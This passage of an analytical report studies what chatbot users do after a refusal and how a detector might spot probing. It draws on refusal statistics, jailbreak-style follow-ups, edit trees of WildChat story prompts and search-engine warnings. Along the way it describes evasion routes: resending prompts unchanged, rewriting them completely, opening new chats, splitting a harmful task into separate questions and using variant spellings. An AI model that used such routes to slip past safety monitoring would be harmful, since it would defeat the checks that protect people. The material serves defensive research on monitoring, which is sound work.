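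Refusals played little part in this. They made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback. This comparison relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback. In the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of what the human readers had marked, so the comparison could have missed a modest link between refusals and complaints. The low overall refusal rate is stronger evidence, because it means that nearly all the rewording in these logs followed some kind of answer from the chatbot.

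People who reword a request after an answer often have a valid complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical feedback from real conversations, including plain repeats and rewordings. A model classified 48% of it as applying to anyone who had asked the same question. It classified the rest as personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In 1,000 cases of the general kind, two models revised the original answers with and without the user's feedback. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller one did so in 53% and 26%.

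Another model judged whether each revision had worked, and on these real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted known errors in good answers, and in that test the automatic judgments agreed well with human ones. So users' complaints often identify real faults that a model would otherwise miss.

Chat users also send follow-ups when nothing has gone wrong. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) compares two ways of using a commercial assistant for creative work. People who searched its gallery reformulated 33.1% of the time, and people who used its chat did so 44.4% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviour, so the higher one doesn't show that the chat worked worse. Gallery users tried another query because the results were irrelevant, while most chat users were looking at a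 design and asking for changes, such as more blue or a bolder font.

This kind of *refining* differs from both struggling and exploring. The user has a definite aim, as a struggling user does, but is making progress towards it. Refining can be impossible to distinguish from dissatisfaction. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a user asks for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more that are creative, and then simply for 20 more. The researchers classed the last message as a new attempt without feedback. The user may have disliked the second list, or may have liked it and wanted more.

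The length of a conversation doesn't show why a user kept going. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that paired chatbot transcripts with users' own accounts, 61.5% of all conversations and 80% of coding conversations had at least one follow-up. One participant sent 16 follow-ups in a conversation that looked productive and rated it 4 out of 5. Only the participant's note showed that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. Another participant stopped after a long coding session because troubleshooting had become too much work.

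### From a failed search to a refusal

Judging by the search studies, a person who quickly rewords a request without changing it much is probably stuck. Whether this also holds after a refusal depends on how closely a refusal resembles a failed search.

When a search engine returns the wrong pages, it has failed to match the query with the right ones, and a better query may fix that. A refusal is similar if the model misread a harmless request, which Zheng and colleagues' tests suggest is common, because the user can correct the misreading by clarifying. If the model understood the request and declined it anyway, there is no misreading to correct, and new wording alone can succeed only by changing the model's decision. Users often can't tell which has happened, because the same short apology may follow either. Honest users will therefore probably try again at least once in both cases. The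 search logs contain no correct refusals, so they can't show how long honest users persist after one.

Searchers also have to guess from the results whether their query was too broad, too narrow or misspelled. A chatbot's refusal can include the reason. If Ruth learns that the chatbot won't help people get into cars that may not be theirs, she knows which fact is missing and can supply it. A reply that addresses the stated reason would be a useful sign of clarification, and search has no equivalent. But Colin can also use the reason to work out what his next story has to explain.

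Some refusals give no reason, which leaves users with no new terms to borrow and no hint of what to change. The people who failed in *Beyond Clicks* were in the same position, and they kept their queries close together because they had learned nothing new from their results. Honest users would presumably repeat themselves more after a refusal like this than after one that gives a reason. If so, a company could produce the pattern its detector looks for by writing uninformative refusals. Testing this would require refusals of both kinds and users who say what they were trying to do.

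Speed is a weaker signal in chat for a similar reason. A searcher who comes back within a minute has probably not found much worth reading, but a refusal may be only two sentences long, so almost anyone who replies to it could do so quickly. The five-minute limit from *Beyond Clicks* would cover most of these replies, so it would not distinguish honest users from those trying to get around the refusal.

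Similarity thresholds also need to be measured again for chatbots. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), nearly 80% of users' chatbot prompts had more than 20 terms, whereas traditional search queries have two to four. The simplest rule in *Beyond Clicks* counts a query as a reformulation if it comes within five minutes of the previous one and the words they share make up at least 35% of the longer query. Changing one word of a three-word query leaves an overlap of 67%, but changing one word of a 25-word prompt leaves 96%. Two prompts that contain the same long document would easily pass the 35% threshold even if they asked for different things.

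Added context can be misread in a similar way. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2025) compared the first and twentieth conversations of regular WildChat users and found that people gave more context as they gained experience. The study covered only opening messages, so it doesn't show what users do after a refusal. Still, it makes it likely that some users who add a job or a purpose on the second try do so because experience has taught them to give more context in general.

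The success rates don't carry over either. Search researchers inferred success from a last click and a long pause. A user whose chat ends after a refusal may have given up, found the answer elsewhere or opened a new conversation. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* describes a milder form of this problem. When people left the chat before exporting a design, the system recorded the export under a different session and counted them as having abandoned the task.

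The findings that carry over best don't depend on clicks, timing or exact amounts of overlap. The number of attempts is weak evidence of why a person is making them. People with one unmet need keep returning to it, and move on when the need changes or they find a substitute. By that standard Colin is clearly struggling, and he would be whether he was a thief or a locksmith.

Ruth's session looks better mainly because a substitute was enough for her. If no roadside service would come to where she was parked, she would have to go back to asking for the method. She might explain about the keys again in different words, or mention that it was getting dark. She would be as honest as before, but her messages would start to look like Colin's.

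## Persistence: what people do after being refused

Ruth and Colin both wrote back after the chatbot refused them, which is unusual. Kireyev examined 22,242 conversations in which a model refused an opening message that a moderation program had scored as at least slightly risky. Users sent another message in about 14% of them. The rest may have given up, looked elsewhere or started a new conversation, which wouldn't be counted here.

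The 14% doesn't measure how many people a refusal drives away, because many chats end after a single answer and people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev controlled for what they had asked.

### Refusals and answers to the same prompt

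A company could measure the effect of refusals by experiment, but it would have to deliberately answer some requests that it thinks it should refuse. Kireyev instead used the fact that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, because its output is partly random. Ten conversations in the WildChat logs opened with an identical request for fan fiction, which GPT-4 Turbo refused in nine of them and answered in one. If only chance determines whether the model refuses, a difference in what users do next must come from the refusal.

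Most prompts have no exact copy, so Kireyev had to find prompts that were nearly the same. The method describes each opening prompt by its risk score and an *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. From these, it estimates two probabilities for every conversation: *e*, the chance that the model would refuse, and *m*, the chance that the user would write again if the model answered. *Y* is 1 if the user did write again and 0 if not, and *p* is the share of all conversations that the model refused. Each conversation then adds one number to an average:

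- a refused conversation adds (*Y* − *m*) / *p*
- an answered conversation adds −*e*(*Y* − *m*) / ((1 − *e*)*p*)

The first formula compares what refused users did with what the method predicts they would have done if the model had answered. The second corrects that prediction using its errors for users who got an answer, giving most weight to prompts the model was likely to refuse.

In one of the nine refused fan-fiction chats, *m* was 0.293, *p* was 0.163 and the user wrote nothing more, so the conversation contributed −1.80. The user who got an answer also wrote nothing more. The estimated chance of that user continuing, 0.371, was therefore too high, and the correction added +2.24. The average over all 36,410 conversations with that version of GPT-4 Turbo was −0.134, which means a refusal made users about 13 percentage points less likely to write again.

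Kireyev applied the method to 15 models and about 354,000 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. Some models appear in more than one set of logs, which gave 19 combinations of model and log set. Of these, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. The table shows the seven with a clear loss and one with a gain. The second column is derived from Kireyev's figures for how much mislabelling would cancel each result.

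| Model and logs | Would have written again after an answer | Change after a refusal, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat, risky prompts | about 34% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), WildChat, risky prompts | about 28% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | about 30% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), WildChat, risky prompts | about 31% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
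| GPT-4o, WildChat, general traffic | about 18% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | about 30% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat, risky prompts | about 10% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, WildChat, risky prompts | about 24% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The true effect could be zero for the six combinations without a clear loss, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of the six was a Llama model that never had the safety training that teaches chatbots to refuse.

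GPT-4o appears twice because Kireyev drew one sample from WildChat's general traffic and another only from prompts with some risk score. Although the model was the same, the drop after a refusal was 7.6 points in the first sample and 2.9 in the second. How people react to a refusal therefore depends partly on who is asking and what they are asking for, so a company can't set its detector's thresholds using data from another company's users.

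The wording of the refusal may matter too. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and long ones to a drop of 9.6, though the intervals overlap. On this model, short refusals mostly made people leave, although honest users might be expected to repeat themselves more after a refusal that explains nothing. Length is only a rough guide to whether a refusal gives a reason, so this doesn't settle how unexplained refusals affect honest users.

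People dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies to the same prompt. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and normal answers 36%. Voters were less harsh on refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. The votes don't show whether people would have tried again, and Kireyev's results suggest that many dissatisfied people leave.

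Kireyev's estimates assume that prompts with the same content are refused or answered mainly by chance. But some feature the embedding misses, such as the prompt's style, could make the model more likely to refuse and the user more likely to stop. Kireyev calculates that, for six of the 13 precise estimates, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

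### What the next message contains

To see what people wrote when they did continue, Kireyev used GPT-5.4-mini to classify all 3,046 post-refusal turns from the 13 combinations and a sample of 2,000 messages that followed an answer. About 13% of the post-refusal turns were empty, which left 2,651 with text.

| Next message, if not empty | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rephrases the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
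| Uses jailbreak-style tactics | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without trying again | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks, closes or makes small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The category in the first row was broader for answered users, so their higher figure doesn't show that people retry more after an answer than after a refusal. It included refining a request, which most people do when a chatbot has given them something to work with. Anyone building a detector still has reason for caution, because going back to the same request is the most common response in both situations.

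The 58% figure doesn't separate users like Ruth from users like Colin either, because "retries or rephrases" covers both correcting a misunderstanding and asking for the same thing in new words. Some of the people in that row were probably clarifying what they meant, but the classification has no separate category for clarification, so the table doesn't show how many.

In Kireyev's table, jailbreak-style tactics, which include asking the model to play a persona, manipulating it and threatening it, were three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. To judge how strongly these tactics suggest an attack, a detector's designer needs to know how much more often attackers use them than honest users do. The table doesn't give that ratio, because the people the model refused and the people it answered both include attackers and honest users in unknown proportions.

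Suppose 1,000 people write again after a refusal, and 195 of them use one of these tactics. All 195 might be after something dangerous, or only 40 might be, with the other 155 writing fiction, annoyed by a mistaken refusal, or testing a trick they read about. The table would look the same in both cases, but the tactic would be much stronger evidence of an attack in the first.

The threefold difference could also arise even if the two groups contained the same kinds of people. Someone who has just received an answer has no refusal to get around, so the same person might use a jailbreak tactic after a refusal but not after an answer. The refused prompts were probably also riskier from the start, since Kireyev sampled the answered conversations by the size of each group and doesn't report matching their prompts for this comparison. And the labels describe the form of a message, so a novelist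 could get the same label as Colin.

Of all 22,242 refused conversations, about 2% continued with a jailbreak-style message and about 7% with a retry or rephrasing. A detector that uses only the messages that follow a refusal in the same conversation therefore has few messages to analyze.

### The group that kept trying

Refusals seemed to make users noticeably more likely to write again in only one of the 13 combinations, GPT-3.5 Turbo on WildChat's risky prompts. Kireyev attributes this to the model's users, many of whom sent the same request repeatedly and treated a refusal as an obstacle to push past.

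The most persistent users stood out for repetition rather than inventiveness. In this group, 41% of post-refusal turns were empty messages, which only give the model another chance to answer, compared with 5.5% or less in every other group. Kireyev also matched refused prompts in this group with answered ones, and in 455 of the 739 pairs the two prompts were almost word for word the same. Jailbreak-style tactics made up 17.3% of the group's non-empty post-refusal turns, slightly below the 19.5% for all groups together.

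Resubmitting a prompt unchanged takes no skill, and a detector can spot it by comparing texts. But a detector that looks for suspicious rewording could miss it, and one that scores only message text would have nothing to score in an empty message. Counting attempts would reveal the repetition in both cases, although the count would also rise if a user kept pressing a button because the page seemed stuck.

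This group also shows how far a few busy users can distort a statistic, because its 8.2-point rise in persistence came from particular people returning to particular requests. About three-quarters of the conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Treating every conversation as independent evidence gives the rise an interval from 6.0 to 10.3, but grouping the conversations by address widens it to −5.9 to 22.2, which includes zero. When Kireyev compared refused prompts only with answered prompts from other addresses, the estimated rise shrank to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

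### Jailbreaks that come first

Unlike the cases discussed so far, many attempts don't start from a refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* arranges WildChat's story requests into *edit trees*, with the earliest prompt as the root and each later prompt attached to the earlier one it most resembles. Of the trees that contained a jailbreak prompt, 83.1% had one at the root, so most of these users began with a jailbreak rather than waiting for the model to refuse a plain request.

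The true share may be lower than 83%. Because the trees link only prompts with similar wording, a user who asked plainly, got a refusal and then rewrote the whole prompt as a jailbreak would start a new tree with the jailbreak at its root. People who reuse the same jailbreak text for every story will also have it at the root almost automatically, since each later version is an edit of a prompt that already contained it. A language model assigned the labels and made some mistakes. But even if the true share were well below 83%, many attempts would still begin with the opening message.

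A detector that starts monitoring only after a refusal would miss many of these attempts. If the opening jailbreak works, there is no refusal. If it fails, the detector may treat it as an ordinary first request and start counting from the next one. If Colin had opened with the short story, the chatbot might have described the method immediately, leaving a session with only one request and one answer. The detector therefore also needs to use the opening message, and whether the model answered it, as evidence.

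Refusals changed what story writers did. The gap in resending described earlier, 17% after a refusal and 8% after an answer, comes from comparing users with themselves, so it isn't just because stubborn people get more refusals. Resending sometimes worked in this study, as it did in Kireyev's.

A long series of edits is weak evidence that a user was struggling with refusals. The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others, and explicit trees were 1.78 times as large as other trees by the same users. When the researchers kept only trees with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large, so most of the extra length seems to come from interest in the subject rather than from refusals. A detector that looked for a sensitive topic combined with many versions would flag many people whom the model had never refused.

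### Whose behaviour the logs record

Both studies draw on WildChat, which gave people free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Kireyev describes WildChat and LMSYS users as leaning towards enthusiasts and testers, who probably enjoy looking for a chatbot's limits more than the average person. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to send disallowed prompts without using their own account. The share of jailbreak-style messages could therefore be much lower on an ordinary commercial service.

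A few people account for much of the activity. The typical user in the story data had one edit tree, and the busiest had 5,560. The better comparisons in both studies therefore group the data by user, though neither study can do this perfectly. WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address, which can change, and LMSYS doesn't identify them at all.

The chats in Kireyev's study date from April 2023 to July 2025, and the newest model used was GPT-4.1-mini. Current models are much more capable and may refuse different requests and phrase refusals differently, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. All the prompts were in English. People who write in a second language may have to rephrase more often to make themselves understood, but we can't tell from these logs whether they do.

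Language models also assigned most of the labels. Kireyev checked the refusal labels with a second program, and the two agreed on 89% of first replies, but much less often in some cases. For example, when GPT-4o-mini replied to general traffic, the second program labeled as answers 82% of the replies Kireyev had counted as refusals, possibly because that model often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. A user who follows up a partial refusal may want only the missing part.

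The most important gap in both studies is that nobody asked the users what they were trying to do. The studies can show that a person sent the same request five times, but not why.

### Searches that meet a block or a warning

Search engines rarely refuse anything, but they block or warn against searches for child sexual abuse material. Such a search is much stronger evidence of a harmful purpose than a question about a locked car. Researchers have also measured what people do after a block or warning, using far more data than chat logs have provided.

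In 2013, Google and Microsoft removed child sexual abuse material from their search results, filtered certain searches and added warnings, after Britain's prime minister publicly called on them to act. *Web-based child pornography* (Steel, 2015) tracked the effect using 72 search terms. On Google, searches for this material fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography held steady. Search volumes on Yandex, a Russian search engine without similar blocks, did not rise to match, so there was no sign that users had moved there in large numbers.

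Steel had only total search volumes, which can't show whether individuals stopped after a warning, moved to file-sharing networks or never began. Searches began to fall in July 2013, when the prime minister made the demand, but the companies didn't announce their measures until November, so the publicity may also have put people off. Steel also had to replace an outdated list of search terms from 2009, and about a fifth of the most popular terms had changed by 2014. Anyone counting searches with the old list would have mistaken some changes of wording for people giving up.

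Evaluations of warning messages come closer to showing what individuals do. From 2021, people in the UK who searched for such material on the pornography site Pornhub saw a warning. From March 2022, a simple chatbot called reThink also offered to put them in touch with a helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings over the project. Most sessions that triggered a warning contained no further search for such material. Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the helpline's website.

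A later review of this work reports that 82% of warned sessions had no further search of this kind. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 86% of refused chats in which the user wrote nothing more, because the Pornhub users mostly stayed on the site and looked at something else, while the chat users left the conversation. A session on Pornhub could also last for weeks, because it ran for as long as the browser kept a tracking file. Scanlan and colleagues also had no data from before the warnings began, so they couldn't measure how many people would have searched only once anyway.

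Whether a person appears to have stopped depends on what the detector catches. Pornhub shows a warning when a search contains one of more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the *reThink chatbot evaluation*, a summary by the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity that helped to run the chatbot. A person who switched to a term missing from the list would have seen no further warning and would have looked in the data like someone who had given up. This may not have happened often, because the list is long and its owners keep updating it, but the evaluation can't rule it out. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it measured the success of its refusals by how rarely users triggered its filter a second time.

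The newest study is *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), and several of its researchers work at Google. It examined a change that Google made to its warning in February 2025. The old warning mainly told people where to report illegal material, while the new one stressed the consequences of looking for it and offered confidential help. The researchers measured how often a session with one search for abuse material contained another, in nine countries that got the new warning and five that had no warning before or after. They compared the change in the two groups over the same weeks, which helps to remove the effect of anything that happened everywhere at once.

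The new warning lowered the share of sessions with a further search by 3.8 percentage points, with an interval from 2.6 to 5.0. In a narrower comparison of European countries, the drop was 5.6 points. Both drops come from improving the wording of an existing warning, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on an offer of help. Umbach and colleagues followed people only within a session, and they point out that the logs would look the same whether someone stopped because of the warning or closed Google and opened a browser built for anonymity.

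A few odd weeks in the data are more useful for the locked car problem than the main result. About five weeks after the change, the difference between the two groups of countries shrank. The researchers traced this to news from Denmark, one of the countries without a warning, where police had arrested a former politician over such material. Many people apparently searched for the story, and Google's classifier counted their searches as attempts to find the material. Most of them searched once and left, so they looked like offenders deterred by a warning, even though Denmark had no warning. So even for one of the least ambiguous kinds of search, the people who stop after one attempt can be mostly people who never wanted the content.

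### Spelling after a ban

Blocking words can also change how a whole community writes. In the early 2010s some Instagram users posted in support of eating disorders and found one another through shared hashtags. Instagram stopped people from searching for several of these tags and attached advisories to others. *#thyghgapp* (2016), by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech, covers 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and finds that the community began using non-standard spellings of the moderated tags to get round the restrictions.

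Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million posts and found that variant spellings became more frequent over time. They also point out that unusual spelling can have little to do with moderation, because a shared way of writing helps a group feel close and set itself apart from outsiders. Some of the later variants may therefore have spread as a group habit among people who had never run into the ban themselves. A person alone with a chatbot has no such group, so a changed spelling after a refusal is probably a more direct response to the refusal, though it could also be a typing error or the correction of one.

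The Instagram example shows that a detector's word list becomes outdated as soon as people know about it. Posts under the new tags served the same purpose as those under the old ones, but a program that recognised only the original spellings would have recorded a drop in the behaviour. Misspellings are less effective against chatbots than against a tag filter because a model can usually interpret them, but a separate program that looks for repeated words in a user's messages may not be able to.

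Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), the university's own account of the research, reports that posts under the variant spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than those of the wider community. The people who kept posting weren't attackers in any ordinary sense. The ban may have pushed people towards more disturbing parts of the site, or the most unwell may have been the least willing to stop. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to sources of help on the page that opened. A chatbot company faces a similar choice when someone asks again about harming themselves after a refusal. The repeated request fits the definition of probing, but the person may need help more urgently than anyone else in the log.

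## The session: which requests belong to one attempt

How persistent people seem after a refusal depends on what counts as one attempt. In Kireyev's figures, someone who opened a new chat and asked again counts as having stopped, while in the Pornhub figures, two searches made two weeks apart could count as persistence. A detector also needs a rule for which requests belong to one attempt before it can count anything.

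Researchers use the word "session" in three main ways. It can mean a stretch of time that ends when the user has been inactive for, say, half an hour, a conversation thread that lasts until the user opens a new chat, or the pursuit of a single need, which lasts until the user meets it or gives up. To detect probing, a system has to identify sessions of the third kind, but a company's logs record only times and threads.

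Suppose Colin asks for the method twice on Monday evening, asks for a pasta recipe in the same chat, and on Tuesday opens a new chat and asks for the method again. He has two sessions under each of the three definitions, but only the third groups his three requests for the method and leaves out the recipe.

### What a time limit gets wrong

A time limit is easy to program and defines exactly where a session ends, but an annotated example in a Yahoo patent shows its weakness. Klinkner and Jones (2011), in *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs*, list 17 searches that one user made over a night in April 2007, the first ten while looking for places to hike near San Francisco. The table gives the need behind each of those ten searches and shows how a five-minute limit would handle the gaps between them.

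| Search | Gap before it | Need | Five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hiking; san francisco | | trails in the area | |
| hiking; san francisco bay area | 4 min 17 s | trails in the area | right |
| ano nuevo state reserve | 4 min 59 s | Año Nuevo reserve | misses the change |
| ano nuevo state reserve; miles | 7 min 54 s | Año Nuevo reserve | splits one need |
| nature trails; san francisco | 3 min 34 s | trails in the area | misses the change |
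| lobos creek trail | 16 min 15 s | Lobos Creek | right |
| china camp state park; san rafael | 3 s | China Camp | misses the change |
| china camp; miles | 2 min 35 s | China Camp | right |
| hike; san francisco | 20 min 2 s | trails in the area | right |
| fort funston | 3 min 19 s | Fort Funston | misses the change |

The five-minute limit classifies four of the nine gaps correctly. A different limit could classify six correctly at best, the same number as a program that ignored the length of the gaps and labeled every one a change of need.

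Much the same happened on a larger scale. Huang and Efthimiadis cite an earlier paper by Jones and Klinkner, which compared ways of deciding whether a search continued the previous one, with exact repeats left out:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five-minute limit, the best of the time limits | 63% |
| Shared words, similar search results and time together | 84% |
| Edit distance alone | 85% |
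| Jones and Klinkner's own combination of measures | 87% |

The patent also gives a baseline of 63.1% for finding these changes, apparently the score for always giving the more common answer. If so, the best time limit did no better than a method that doesn't use the log.

Edit distance did nearly as well as the full combination. Klinkner and Jones divide the number of edits by the length of the longer query, so that long queries don't look different just because they are long. Edit distance suits searches of two or three words, where people often leave most of the text unchanged, but it would be less useful for a prompt that someone had rewritten as a short story.

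Considering shared words as well as time can also produce more false session boundaries. In another comparison that Huang and Efthimiadis cite, a method that used time alone found 62% of the session boundaries, and 73% of the boundaries it drew were real. When the method also considered shared words, it found 98% of the boundaries, but only 60% of those it drew were real. In a detector of probing, each false boundary could split one attempt into two.

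*Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* reports a contrary result. Its method finds bursts in each user's own activity instead of applying one time limit to everybody, and it doesn't use the text of the searches. On extracts from the AOL log, its session boundaries matched those of human judges 98% of the time. But the judges almost certainly weren't marking every change of need, because a method that ignores the words can't detect that someone has switched from Lobos Creek to China Camp in three seconds. It probably finds when a person sat down to search and when they stopped, which is useful but different from finding when their need changed.

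### Grouping requests by need

The system in Klinkner and Jones's patent groups requests by need in two steps. First, it compares each request in the log with the one before, using measures such as edit distance, shared words and the time between them. It splits the log into runs wherever a program trained on examples labelled by people predicts that the need has changed. Second, it compares requests that aren't neighbours and joins those that seem to serve the same need.

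The hiking example needs both steps. The user searched for trails in general, turned to particular parks, and came back to the general search twice. Even a program that found every change of need would leave the general searches in three separate runs until it compared the runs. Colin's pasta recipe separates his requests for the method in the same way.

The second step is much harder to do well. Most pairs of searches by the same user have nothing to do with each other, so always answering that they serve different needs was right 94.75% of the time. The best single measure, the proportion of words in common, raised this to 95.27%. Almost all of that accuracy comes from pairs that nobody would have linked, so it doesn't show better performance than the 85% for neighbouring searches.

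The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of requests. A user with 400 requests has 79,800 pairs, and a system that wrongly links one pair in a thousand would make about 80 false links, each of which could join two unrelated needs.

Splitting one attempt into several helps someone who is probing the system, because each part looks like a first try. Treating separate needs as one attempt hurts honest users with unusual interests. For example, a crime novelist might ask about a poison for one chapter and a lock for another, and be refused both times. If the system groups the two requests together, the novelist will appear to have kept trying after a refusal.

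The whole approach is also circular, as Huang and Efthimiadis describe. A session consists of a first request and its reformulations, so knowing where every session began and ended would reveal which requests were reformulations, and vice versa. A detector starts with neither piece of information. It has to recognise that Colin's short story is the old request in a new form before it can place the two in one session, but it uses the session to judge whether he is rewording the same request.

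The rule that divides requests into sessions can hide the repeated attempts it misses. Suppose a system starts a new session whenever a request shares no words with the previous one. If Colin rewrites his request completely each time, the system will record his four requests as four separate sessions. Its statistics will show no persistence. They will also show that nobody changes all their words within a session, but only because the rule starts a new session whenever someone does. In the AOL log, about one reformulation in five was a semantic rephrasing that the thirteen rules missed, and Huang and Efthimiadis could estimate that share only because they had read the searches themselves.

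Human labels are the usual way to avoid this circularity. They can be used to train the system and check its mistakes, although labellers are also guessing what the user needs from the words. Chat gives labellers slightly more evidence than search does, because users can link two requests explicitly, for example by writing "as I said before".

### Following edits from one conversation to the next

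*The Garden of Forking Prompts* tests how well word overlap and time can link related prompts without using conversation boundaries. It builds edit trees from 275,635 story prompts in WildChat.

They compared only the first 300 tokens of each prompt, a token being a word or a piece of one, and linked two prompts if at least half of their distinct three-token sequences appeared in both. A cluster contains every prompt connected by a chain of these links, so a first draft and a tenth can be in the same cluster with little text in common, as long as the drafts in between connect them.

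The method can link versions of a long prompt through many small edits, but it loses track of a short prompt after a few. If each token is a word, changing one word in the middle of a prompt alters three sequences. A prompt of 114 words, the median length, could then have about 12 scattered words changed and still be linked to the earlier version. For a prompt of 20 words, the shortest the study included, the limit would be two.

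About a quarter of the prompts matched no other prompt. Some were presumably one-off requests and others complete rewrites, and word overlap can't distinguish the two.

The researchers then used both time and similarity to link the prompts in each cluster into a tree. Similarity shows when a user has gone back from the fourth version to the second, whereas ordering by time alone would treat every prompt as an edit of the one just before it. After removing 1.55% of the links because the two texts were too different, they had 24,291 trees. Half contained three prompts or fewer, and the largest had 1,811.

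Two people checked 100 pairs of prompts, half from the same cluster and half from different ones, and agreed with the clustering every time. This is good evidence that the links are real. It is weaker evidence about missed links, because the researchers picked the different-cluster pairs at random, and two random story prompts are usually easy to tell apart.

The figure mentioned earlier, that 94.2% of edited prompts had their closest earlier version in a different conversation, overstates how often reformulation in general crosses conversations. The study left out prompts of under 20 words and did not look at requests to revise a story the chatbot had just written, such as asking it to make the story about a cat, and people make these changes within the same conversation.

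It does mean that a monitor confined to one thread would miss most edits where the user changes the whole prompt and sends it again. Retries after a refusal also succeeded more often in a new thread than in the old one, so the monitor would tend to miss the successful retries, which matter most. If Colin opened a new chat for each of his excuses, the monitor would treat his four chats as first requests from four different people.

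### From network addresses to accounts

To follow a user from one chat to the next, a company needs some reason to think the same person is typing. For this, WildChat had only hashed IP addresses, which are codes that stand in for the address of a user's internet connection.

These codes did not identify individual users reliably. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that prompts from different addresses often fell into the same cluster. Different people may have copied the same prompt from a forum or chat group, but the researchers thought it simpler to suppose that one person had used several networks or a VPN, which sends traffic through another address. They therefore merged any addresses whose prompts clustered together and called each result an "inferred user". They found 2,604 inferred users with at least two near-identical prompts.

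Merging can't correct the opposite error, in which a family or an office shares one address and its members look like one person. It is also circular again, because it treats similar prompts as evidence that two addresses belong to one user, then counts those prompts as that user's repeated edits. This is acceptable in a study of how people write stories, where an occasional mistake changes an average only slightly. In a detector, two strangers who had copied the same prompt would share a record, and one could lose access because the other's requests were refused. The busiest inferred user's 5,560 trees may come from one person or from several people using the same template.

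An account is a better link, because a user who signs in keeps the same identity on any network. It also lets a company set the problem of session boundaries aside and judge the person's whole history. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, which works as follows:

1. A filter that they had trained on examples of attacks scores each prompt for harm.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, or all of them if there are fewer.
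3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests.

The tests used simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. The AUC of 0.86 given earlier for Llama-3-70B comes from these tests. It means the monitor would rank a harmful user below a harmless one about one time in seven. The monitor produced many more false alarms when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.

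This monitor estimates whether a user is dangerous, not whether several requests belong to one attempt. Brown and colleagues filled each simulated history with prompts drawn at random, so their harmful users weren't pursuing a single need across messages. The monitor also sorts the stored prompts by score, which loses their order, and the buffer doesn't show which ones the chatbot refused. The case against Colin depends on both the order and the refusals. His requests are polite, so in a long history they might not be among the 30 that the monitor keeps.

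Long histories create another difficulty because the monitor shows the judge only the most suspicious prompts. If one harmless prompt in a hundred looks alarming, a user who has sent ten prompts has about a 10% chance of having sent at least one of these, while a user who has sent 400 has a 98% chance and will have sent four on average. The judge therefore has to allow for how much a person uses the service. It would also have to allow for the person's work, since a locksmith's 30 most suspicious prompts would probably all be about locks.

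Account-level monitoring can nevertheless catch some harmful tasks that a search for reformulations would miss. A person who splits such a task into separate questions may get an answer to each one, leaving no refusal or reformulation to detect. Examining the questions together might still reveal the task.

All of this depends on the company being able to tell which requests come from the same user. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when it can't, and users can keep retrying, no monitor that reads only the requests can keep both successful attacks and false blocks low. A company could ask for a phone number or an identity document to make accounts harder to replace. This would exclude people who can't or won't provide one and link everything other users type to their real names.

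### What linked histories give away

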